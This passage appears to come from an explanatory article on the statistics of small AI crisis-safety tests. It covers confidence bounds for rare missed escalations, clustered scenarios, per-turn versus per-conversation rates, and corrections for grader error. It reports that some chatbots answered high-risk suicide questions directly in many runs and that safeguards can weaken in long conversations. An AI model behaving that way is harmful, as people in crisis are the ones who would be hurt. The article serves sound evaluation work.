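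The 92.5% is an average that weights all true rates from 0 to 1 equally. It understates the problem for rare failures because only one in twenty of those rates is below 5%. For a test of 100 conversations, the normal interval's exact coverage is 87% at a true rate of 2% and 63% at 1%.

The same design favors the uniform-prior interval. A 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average when the true rates come from the analyst's assumed prior, as they did here. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with other distributions of true rates, and with success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior did not match the true rates, the credible intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the sample size increased. A 95% success rate corresponds to a 5% miss rate, which is version B's observed rate. The checks did not go below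 that, and a developer would hope that a crisis feature's true miss rate is well below 5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, covers rare failures better. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI tests automatically, and its defaults rest on simulations. For yes-or-no results, Arawjo used 12 fixed true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Besides the average coverage, he reports the worst coverage in any single combination:

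| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The worst case of 16.6% is very close to what theory predicts. With ten items and a true failure rate of 2%, 82% of samples contain no failures, and the normal interval and the bootstrap miss the true rate in all of those samples. Arawjo also tried four more elaborate versions of the bootstrap, and none did better than 16.6% in its worst case. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

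Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of large real benchmarks, treating each model's score on the full benchmark as the true value. The intervals ranked similarly, with average coverage of 90.6% for the normal interval, 95.8% for Wilson's and 97.5% for Clopper–Pearson. His package uses Wilson's interval for a single yes-or-no rate. He found Jeffreys' interval about as good but didn't use it, mainly to keep to non-Bayesian methods.

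### Is the exact interval too cautious?

All three studies favor Wilson's interval over Clopper–Pearson, which Brown and colleagues call "wastefully conservative". Clopper–Pearson is called "exact" because it is calculated from binomial probabilities, but its coverage is not exactly 95%. Coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% at every true rate, and because misses come in whole numbers, it is usually higher.

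The overshoot is large when failures are rare. With 40 conversations and no misses, the Clopper–Pearson interval reaches up to 8.8%, and more misses raise the upper end further. If the true rate is below 8.8%, the upper end can never be too low, so the half of the permitted 5% error allowed for that mistake goes unused. This is why the interval's coverage was about 99% at every rate in the table for 40 conversations.

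Critics of the Clopper–Pearson exact interval argue that a 95% interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, and that extra width hides information. For small samples (40 or fewer), Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger ones, they suggest Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to teach. They would accept Clopper–Pearson only when someone insists on guaranteed coverage of at least the stated level, and even then they say better exact methods exist.

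For a two-sided interval, the critics of the exact interval have the stronger argument, and even a reader who worries about unsafe systems has little reason to avoid Wilson's. The exact interval is 8% wider than Wilson's for version B and 10% wider on average in Arawjo's simulations. For version B, the upper ends of the two intervals differ by less than half a percentage point. When the true rate is below 8.7%, Wilson's interval for 40 conversations can miss it only by starting too high, which overstates the danger.

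A one-sided upper bound is different. Brown and colleagues note that the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution causes larger errors in one-sided intervals, and their recommendations are for two-sided ones. To get a one-sided 95% bound from Wilson's formula, we replace 1.96 with 1.645 and keep only the upper end. With no misses, this simplifies to

z² / (n + z²)

For version A, Wilson's one-sided bound is 2.71/42.71, or 6.3%, compared with the exact bound of 7.2%. Comparing only the two-sided intervals would not reveal this gap, because both methods happen to give 8.8% there. For a zero count, Wilson's two-sided limit uses 3.84 where the exact method has roughly 3.69, and Wilson's slightly larger denominator cancels the difference. In the one-sided case, Wilson's formula uses 2.71 where the exact method has 3.00, the number in the rule of three, so Wilson's bound is lower.

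Suppose a company will release a system only if the upper bound on its missed-escalation rate is below 6.5%. With Wilson's bound, a system that misses 0 of 40 escalations passes. But a system with a true rate of exactly 6.5% scores 0/40 in 6.8% of tests, so the company would approve it more often than the 5% of the time that a 95% bound should allow. With the exact bound, version A fails under this rule, as it should.

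The excess error is modest, but it matters when the bound is used to decide whether a product reaches people in crisis, because they are the ones a false assurance would harm and the company could have avoided the error with little extra testing. An exact bound of 6.3% takes 46 conversations without a miss, only six more than Wilson's formula needs. Guaranteed coverage is also easier to defend to a regulator than coverage that is good on average, since nobody knows the true miss rate.

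For version B, Wilson's method gives a one-sided bound of 14.0% and the exact method gives 14.9%. The normal approximation gives 10.7%, which is low enough to change a decision.

### Choosing a method by the claim

The right method depends on what the developer wants to say about the system:

- To claim that the system misses *no more than* some share of escalations, use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It suits release decisions, safety cases and anything that an outsider may hold the company to.
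- To show an estimate with its uncertainty, for instance in a chart of several versions, use the two-sided Wilson interval. The same formula works for the over-escalation rate.
- To state how *probable* it is that the true rate is below some value, use a credible interval and name the prior. The uniform prior is the safer default for rare failures, because it gives higher upper limits than the Jeffreys prior.

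None of these claims calls for the normal approximation or the bootstrap when misses are this rare. With hundreds of misses, all the methods would give nearly the same answer, but Wilson's interval is just as easy to calculate, and using it every time avoids having to decide how many misses are enough for the other methods to be reliable.

The developer has to choose the formula before the test, as with the choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval. Otherwise the developer could report 14.9%, 14.6% (uniform prior), 14.0% or 13.2% (Jeffreys prior) as the 95% upper bound for version B. If the company's threshold were 14%, whether version B passed would depend on the formula.

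## How much information do repeated runs and related conversations add?

The intervals so far were calculated as if version A's 40 results were independent. The results would not be independent if the developer had written only eight scenarios and worded each one five ways. A system that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other four correctly too, so the 40 results would provide less information than 40 independent ones.

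### Turns, runs, conversations and scenarios

A test can count four different things:

- A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it.
- A run is one pass of the system through a test conversation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same conversation can end differently.
- A conversation is one item in the test set, with its own wording and its own reference label.
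- A scenario is the situation behind a conversation, such as a divorced father putting his affairs in order. Several conversations can be variants of one scenario.

A developer who tests eight scenarios, with five variants of each, ten runs per variant and 20 turns per run, would have 8,000 replies to grade. The developer could truthfully report the test size as 8, 40, 400 or 8,000. The confidence interval formulas use the number of independent results, which depends on which rate the developer wants to estimate.

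### The rate on these scenarios and the rate on new ones

Suppose the developer runs each of version A's 40 conversations ten times and finds no misses in 400 runs. The developer may want to estimate the rate on these conversations, which is the average probability that version A misses an escalation in a new run of this exact set. Every run adds information about that rate, so the exact formula with *n* = 400 gives an upper bound of 0.7%. The bound holds even if some conversations are harder than others, because for a given average rate, 400 clean runs are most likely when all the conversations are equally hard.

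The other target is the rate on new scenarios of the same kind. If version A either always escalates or never escalates in a given conversation, the last nine of the ten runs only repeat the first result, and the upper bound stays at 7.2%.

The rate on these conversations is useful for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work. Repeated runs also expose unreliable behaviour. If the system misses a particular escalation in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one miss. But real users' conversations will differ from the developer's 40 scripts, so a claim about users' safety needs the rate on new scenarios.

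*Beyond Simulations*, a study led by Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, reran four published safety tests. One of them has 20 prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 answered each prompt 100 times, and a language model acting as grader judged all 2,000 answers safe. The upper bound on GPT-5's unsafe-answer rate is 0.15% for those 20 prompts, but 13.9% for new prompts of the same kind.

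Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows when extra runs stop helping. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If the system answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here *x* is the system's long-run average score on a question, so Var(*x*) measures how much that score varies across questions. E(σ²) is the average run-to-run variance on a single question. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

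Some testers remove the run-to-run variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. Lowering the temperature can also bias the result, because a conversation in which the system misses the escalation in one run out of five might become one in which it never misses it. Testers should use the same temperature as the product.

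### The design effect

A cluster is a group of results that tend to agree, and the intracluster correlation, *r*, measures how strongly they agree. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it as *b*/(*b* + *w*), where *b* is the variance between clusters and *w* is the variance within them. *r* ranges from 0, when two results from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, to 1, when all the results in a cluster are the same.

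With *m* results in each cluster, the variance of the observed rate is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry as much information. We can put this number into the formula for a test with no misses to get an approximate upper bound. If version A's 40 conversations are eight scenarios with five variants each, the bound depends on *r* as follows:

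| Intracluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 28.6 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 20.1% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 | 31.2% |

Writing more variants of the same eight scenarios would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by *r*. At *r* = 0.5 that limit is 16, which corresponds to an upper bound of 17%. Similarly, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

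In medical research, *r* is often small. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Even an *r* of 0.05, with 20 learners per site, nearly doubles the number of learners a study needs. *r* should be higher in a chatbot test, because five rewordings of one crisis script have much more in common than 20 learners at one site.

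### Why a test with no misses can't reveal the correlation

The analyst would normally estimate *r* from the results. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* describes one method. The analyst calculates the variance of the observed rate twice, once allowing for clusters and once ignoring them, and divides the first by the second to get the design effect. Rearranging the formula above then gives *r*.

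For version A, all 40 results are the same, so both variances are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Version A might have a tiny chance of failing on any conversation, independently of the others. Or it might fail every time on one scenario in ten, and none of those scenarios happened to be among these eight. Both explanations fit the results, so the developer can't tell from the test which row of the table to use.

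Version B's two misses don't help much in estimating *r* either, because the estimate would be 0.21 if both came from variants of the same scenario and slightly below zero if they came from different scenarios.

The developer could borrow a value of *r* from an earlier version of the system that missed more escalations, but an update may have changed how failures cluster. The safe choice is to count scenarios instead of conversations. Version A had no misses in any of eight scenarios, so at 95% confidence, it would miss at least one of five variants in no more than 31.2% of scenarios. The share of individual conversations it misses can't be higher than the share of scenarios with a miss, so the 31.2% limit applies to conversations too, for every value of *r*, as long as the scenarios are independent.

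### Thirty questions with 100 answers each

A second rerun in *Beyond Simulations* used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five risk levels. The researchers put each question 100 times to each of Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for 12,000 runs in total. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply answered the question directly. Direct answers can be counted the same way as missed escalations, although the two differ, since a reply can answer the question and also give a hotline number.

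Six questions carried a very high risk, and direct answers to them could help someone end their life. GPT-5.1 answered directly in 13.67% of its 600 runs on these questions, compared with 0.17% for Ash. A chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if both systems had the same rate, gives a value of 84.92. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

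Almost all of this comes from one question, which GPT-5.1 answered directly in 81 of 100 runs. It gave one direct answer to another of the six questions and none to the remaining four. Ash gave one direct answer across all 600 runs. The study attributes GPT-5.1's average to this outlier and publishes the rate for every question, so a reader can redo the comparison using questions rather than runs as the unit of analysis.

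The six differences between GPT-5.1 and Ash are 81, 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1 percentage points. Their average and its standard error are both 13.5 points, so a t-test gives a p-value of 0.36. A t-test on six such skewed numbers is only a rough guide, but these questions clearly don't show that GPT-5.1 would do worse than Ash on other very-high-risk questions. More runs wouldn't change that. If the researchers had asked each question 10,000 times and got the same percentages, chi-square would have risen to about 8,500, but the average difference would still equal its standard error.

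The design effect gives a similar result. GPT-5.1's answers to the six questions have an estimated *r* of about 0.77, so the 600 runs provide about as much information as eight independent runs.

The finding about this one question is still serious. GPT-5.1 gave 81 direct answers to it and Ash gave none, a difference that chance can't explain. Anyone who asks GPT-5.1 the question in the same way will probably get a direct answer, and OpenAI should fix that whatever the average for the group is.

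The difference on the five high-risk questions is better supported. GPT-5.1 answered each question in 21% to 100% of runs, and Ash never answered any of them. Counting each question as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.007. This is weaker evidence than the reported chi-square of 650 suggests, but the difference appears on every question. It arises partly because Ash seldom answers any question directly. Ash did so in only 5.25% of runs on the least risky questions, which asked for things like national statistics.

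Repeated runs of the same scenario also seem to pass or fail together in a test by Rosebud, a company that makes an AI journal. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports results for 41 models on five single-message self-harm scenarios, with ten runs of each, and gives each model's share of critical failures "out of 50 runs". For 23 of the 41 models, that share is exactly 20%, 40% or 60%, as it would be if a model always failed one, two or three of the scenarios and always passed the rest. A model with an independent 20% chance of failing each run would fail exactly ten of the 50 runs in only 14% of tests.

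Two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7, had no critical failures in 50 runs. The upper bound on their failure rate is 5.8% for the five scenarios tested. For new scenarios, the rate could be as high as 45%, because the 50 runs cover only five scenarios.

### Clustered standard errors

When a test has many clusters and plenty of failures, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this kind of data. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every result and adds up the differences within each cluster. The standard error is then

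√(sum of the squared cluster totals) / n

If the results in a cluster are unrelated, their differences from the overall average tend to cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the results agree, those differences add up before they are squared, so the standard error grows.

Miller compared both standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic models:

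| Benchmark | Cluster | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring each ratio gives the design effect. Combined with the average cluster sizes, the design effects imply an *r* of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. MGSM's translations of one maths problem are probably the closest of the three to rewordings of one crisis script, so an *r* of 0.5 for version A is high but not extreme.

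*evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing language-model tests, applies the same method to repeated runs by treating all the runs of an item as one cluster. It cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated runs can more than triple the standard error, but his threefold increase comes from questions that share a passage. The increase from repeated runs can be smaller or much larger, depending on *r* and the number of runs.

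Clustered standard errors work badly when misses are rare. For version A, every difference from the average is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as with the ordinary normal interval. Version B's clustered standard error is 4.7 percentage points if both misses were variants of one scenario and 3.1 if they came from different scenarios. The second figure is smaller than the ordinary standard error of 3.5, so correcting for clustering would narrow the interval, but only because of how two misses happened to fall among eight clusters.

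### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes clustering by giving each scenario its own miss rate. These rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* = *dp* and *b* = *d*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall miss rate and *d* controls how similar the scenarios' rates are. The intracluster correlation is 1/(*d* + 1). When *d* is large, every scenario's rate is close to *p*, while a *d* near zero means the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given scenario.

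The chance of no misses in one scenario with five variants is the product of five fractions, [*d*(1 − *p*) + *j*] / (*d* + *j*), with *j* running from 0 to 4. Raising that product to the eighth power gives the chance of version A's result. At *r* = 0.5, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 15.6%, so the model's upper bound is 15.6%. The earlier table's bound of 20.1%, which uses the design effect, is therefore conservative at this value of *r*. The bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, which isn't enough to give the exact chance of seeing no misses.

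Because *r* is unknown, Bowyer and colleagues put a prior on it. They use a uniform prior for the overall rate and an exponential prior with mean 1 for *d*, which gives a 63% chance that *r* is above 0.5. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of *p* and *d* from the priors and weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts. It then resamples the pairs by weight and calculates the interval from the resampled values of *p*. For version A, this model gives a 95% upper limit of about 20%, compared with 7.0% for the uniform prior without clustering. The increase depends heavily on the prior for *d*, because a test without misses provides so little information about *r*.

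Bowyer and colleagues tested the model on simulated clustered data. In small tests, the ordinary normal interval, the clustered normal interval and the bootstrap all contained the true rate less often than they should. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent results, also contained it too rarely. Only the beta-binomial interval had the right coverage at every sample size. Developers with small tests should therefore not rely on the clustered normal interval, which Miller recommends.

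As in the simulation of independent questions, the data came from the same model and priors that the analysis assumed, which favours the beta-binomial interval. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level when the researchers repeated their checks with other success rates, but they kept the assumed distribution of *d*. The checks don't show how the interval would perform if crisis scenarios clustered more strongly than the prior implies, or if the true miss rate were well below 5%.

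There is no well-tested alternative for this situation. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* notes that the usual large-sample formulas are unsuitable for rates near zero, and that nobody had evaluated the replacements used in its software on clustered data. The same doubt applies to Version A's approximate bounds, which are based on the effective sample size.

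*Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* found that the shape of the distribution between clusters also affects coverage when events are uncommon and clusters differ a lot. It recommends random-effects logistic regression, a related model, and warns that the average rate over all clusters can be very different from the rate in a typical cluster. In a beta-binomial model with an average miss rate of 5% and *r* = 0.5, the median scenario has a miss rate of about one in a million. A developer who reported that rate would make the system look almost perfect, although it would miss one escalation in 20 on average.

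### From turns to conversations

Counting turns produces the largest samples and the lowest failure rates. If a system has a probability *q* of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *T* turns is

1 − (1 − q)^T

A 1% chance of an unsafe reply per turn becomes an 8.6% chance of at least one over nine turns, 18% over 20 turns and 39% over 50. A developer who reports that 99% of replies are safe could therefore have a system that gives an unsafe reply in about two out of five 50-turn conversations.

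Another of the reruns in *Beyond Simulations* tested whether a user could talk a system into describing methods of self-harm by claiming an academic interest. It used one scenario with nine scripted user messages. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of five models and counted every turn, which produced 4,500 replies. Ash gave 899 safe replies out of 900. Treating the turns as independent gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its unsafe-reply rate. Counted by conversation, one of Ash's 100 contained an unsafe reply, and the upper bound on that rate is 4.7%. Both bounds provide little evidence about other self-harm scenarios, because the test contained only one.

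Some of the nine turns had almost no chance of failing. In one, the user only accepts an offer to talk. Like the recipe chats in the first section, such turns increase the denominator but add little information about the missed-escalation rate.

Turns in one conversation aren't independent trials, because the system reads its own earlier replies before writing the next. Once it has listed methods, a request for more detail is easier to grant. If it has refused, the later scripted messages are requests to add to a list that doesn't exist. The blank replies in DistressBench also came in sequences.

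When failures cluster like this, the formula overstates how many conversations contain a failure. GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies in 100 runs of an 11-turn suicide scenario, or 1.1% of turns. From that count alone, we can conclude only that between 2% and 12% of conversations failed, because the 12 replies could have come from as few as 2 runs or as many as 12.

The per-turn chance of a miss also changes as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long interactions, so a rate measured over the first five turns may greatly underestimate the rate at the fiftieth.

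For missed escalations, dependence can have the opposite effect. Suppose the scoring rule gives the system three chances to escalate, and it misses each one 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, it would miss all three in only 2.7% of conversations. But if it fails because it doesn't recognise the man's letter to his daughter as a warning sign, it will probably miss all three, and the missed-escalation rate could be as high as 30%. A developer can't work out that rate from turn-level results without knowing how often the failures occur together, which is another reason to give each conversation a single verdict.

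## How do grading errors change a rare rate?

A grader, either a person or another language model, reads each conversation and decides whether the system missed an escalation. The intervals so far depend on every verdict being correct. But when real misses are rare, even a careful grader can make more mistakes than there are misses.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real missed escalations that it flags. Its false-flag rate is the share of successful escalations that it flags as misses. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-flag rate.

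### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system misses 2% of escalations, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-flag rate of 3%. In 1,000 escalation-required conversations, the system misses 20, and the grader flags 18 of those. It also wrongly flags about 29 of the other 980. The developer would report a rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flags would be wrong.

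With *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false-flag rate and *p* for the true miss rate, the rate that the grader reports is, on average,

s × p + f × (1 − p)

| True miss rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 62% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 39% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |

A developer who cuts the true rate from 2% to 1% would see the reported rate drop by less than a fifth. A system that never misses an escalation would still get at least one false flag in 70% of tests with 40 conversations.

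Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*). For this grader it is 23%. On average, the grader makes the system look worse than it is when the true rate is below 23%, and better when the rate is above it. Miss rates in crisis tests should be far below 23%, so false flags usually distort the estimate more than missed failures do.

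How often a grader agrees with people is the usual evidence that it works, but this figure can be misleading when missed escalations are rare. This grader's verdict would be right for 96.9% of conversations, while a grader that never flagged anything would be right for 98%.

### When the grader flags nothing

Version A's result of 0/40 has the opposite problem, that the grader may have overlooked real misses. If its sensitivity is 70%, it flags only 70% of real misses. The upper bound of 7.2% then applies to the rate of flagged misses, and the bound on the rate of all misses is 7.2% / 0.7, or about 10%. This holds for any false-flag rate, because false flags only make a result of 0/40 less likely.

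The developer also has to estimate the grader's sensitivity. Suppose the grader catches nine of ten known misses. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 9/10 runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the upper limit on the rate of misses the grader flags and another 2.5% for the lower limit on its sensitivity. Version A's upper bound is then 8.8% / 0.555, or 15.9%, more than twice the bound that treats the grader's labels as correct.

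If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this, in a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A language model also scored the conversations, and in a larger set it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220, but the pass/fail check did not use its scores. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule.

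These numbers come from one company's ordering system, which was connected in an unusual way, so they are weak evidence about crisis tests. The case does show that sensitivity should be measured across the whole pipeline. A developer should run known misses through it and check whether they are counted in the reported number, not just whether the grading model notices them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

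If we know the grader's error rates, we can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Writing *q* for the reported rate, the formula above rearranges in two steps:

q = f + (s − f) × p

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) recovers the true rate of 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models.

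The correction works on average, but it can give a negative rate in a small test. If the grader flags one of 40 conversations, the reported rate is 2.5%, which is lower than the 3% expected from false flags alone, so the corrected rate is −0.6%. With a true rate of 2%, the corrected rate would be negative in 43% of tests of this size, because the grader would flag one conversation or none.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative estimates with zero. In a report on missed escalations, a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that there were no misses. It means only that the grader flagged no more conversations than the assumed error rates would produce if the system had missed no escalations.

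A corrected rate can also be negative because the grader's error rates were poorly estimated. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film dataset, it estimated its grader's specificity from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the usual correction treats the error rates as known, although they are always estimates. To see how much this matters, take the reported rate of 4.7% again and vary one input at a time:

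- Catching nine of ten known misses leaves the sensitivity anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The corrected rate then ranges from 3.3% to 1.8%.
- Wrongly flagging three of 100 successful escalations leaves the false-flag rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. The corrected rate then ranges from 4.6% to −4.6%.

When a failure is rare, its estimated rate depends far more on the grader's false-flag rate than on its sensitivity, because the grader could falsely flag almost every conversation. Sensitivity matters most when the grader flags nothing and the developer wants an upper bound on the failure rate.

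Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. Its core is the approximate variance of the corrected rate,

[Var(q) + (1 − p)² × Var(f) + p² × Var(s)] / (s − f)²

where each Var is a binomial variance, such as *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* for the reported rate. As in the Agresti–Coull interval, they add a few imaginary results to each count so that small samples don't give a variance of zero.

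Suppose the grader flags two of version B's 40 conversations, and its error rates are estimated from the 9/10 and 3/100 above. The corrected rate is 2.3%, with an interval from 0% to 18.3%. With perfect grading, Wilson's interval was 1.4% to 16.5%. The corrected interval starts at zero because this grader would flag an average of 1.2 conversations out of 40 even if the system never missed an escalation, so two flags don't prove that there was a real miss.

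The variance formula also shows why a poor grader makes the estimate so imprecise. Its denominator contains *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags misses and successes equally often. When J is close to zero, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

Correcting a rate for grading errors can increase its average error, according to earlier epidemiology work cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). This can easily happen in a small crisis test. With 40 test conversations, a true rate of 2%, and the grader's error rates estimated from ten misses and 30 successes, the corrected rate is typically off by 5.2 percentage points and the raw rate by 4.3. The raw rate is still a poor choice because part of its error is a bias that more test conversations would not remove. But the correction needs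 many more than 30 graded successes before it helps.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gets by without separate estimates of sensitivity and false flags. It uses human verdicts on a random sample of the test itself to measure how far off the grader is on average. Suppose the developer has 1,000 escalation-required conversations:

1. The grader reads all 1,000 and flags 47, or 4.7%.
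2. A clinician reads 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and finds two misses, or 2%.
3. The grader had flagged five of those 100, including both real misses. It therefore reported 5% where the clinician found 2%, an excess of three percentage points.
4. Subtracting this excess from the grader's overall rate gives 4.7% − 3%, or 1.7%.

The result is right on average however bad the grader is, as long as the sample is random and the clinician's verdicts are correct, but it can be imprecise. The standard error here is about 1.7 percentage points, while the clinician's 100 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 2% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Giving the grader full weight has made the estimate less precise, because three false flags in a sample of 100 add more noise than the other 900 conversations remove.

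A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and with a weight of 0 the grader has no effect on the estimate. PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance, which here is 0.4. The estimate becomes 1.9%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

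Arawjo, whose evalstats package uses PPI++, gives a formula for what the grader contributes. If *n* of *N* conversations have human verdicts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, the effective sample size is

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

In this example *ρ*² is 0.39, so the clinician's 100 verdicts plus the grader's 1,000 are worth about 154 human verdicts. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and thinks a grader with a *ρ*² below 0.2 isn't worth using. The developer also must not tune the grader on the sampled conversations, since that would make it look more accurate than it is.

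An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would extend below zero, as with the normal interval. Arawjo's package instead applies the PPI correction to Wilson's interval.

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Fiedler reports that PPI++ was more precise than Rogan–Gladen in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially with weak graders. Lee and colleagues reply that PPI can be biased if the conversations with human verdicts differ from the test conversations. Rogan–Gladen can still be used in that case, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. This helps when failures are rare, because a developer can measure sensitivity on a separate set full of known misses.

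Fiedler's own results cast doubt on that proviso. He had one model grade two other models' answers to biology questions from an existing benchmark. The grader's Youden's J was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. When he used the grader's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores, a comparison in the biology data favored the wrong model with high confidence. A developer should therefore measure the error rates again for each version of a system, and should be wary of measuring them on misses that are very different from the system's own.

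### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers skip the correction. They check the grader against a small human sample, report good agreement, and then run ordinary statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice by comparing equally good systems, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time.

For scores on a scale from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range labelled "almost perfect" in textbooks. This is probably because a grader can agree closely with people and still be slightly too generous to one system. With less random noise in the grader's scores, that small bias is more likely to show up in a statistical test as a difference between the systems.

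Yes-or-no verdicts, the kind used for missed escalations, gave better results. Arawjo measured agreement on them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. False findings were less common at higher kappa, but they still occurred about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with two trained human raters. A test on the models' raw scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With PPI and human scores for 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays, and the corrected test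 found a significant difference in 5% of them.

The package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system. The package's main function also needs at least 50 graded items, so it would not produce a corrected rate for version A's 40 conversations. People should read every conversation in a set that small.

### Which conversations should people read?

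Fifteen or even 30 random labels are too few when misses are rare, though they may be enough for essay scores, where every essay provides information about the grader. If the true rate is 2%, a random sample of 25 conversations has a 60% chance of containing no misses, in which case it provides no information about the grader's sensitivity. The sample needs 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

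A sample of 25 can also fail to reveal a grader's errors. The grader in the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 3% false flags, would agree with the clinician on all 25 conversations in 45% of samples. PPI would then treat it as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary conversations to the labelled set, one with a false flag and one with an overlooked miss, and disclosing the addition in the report.

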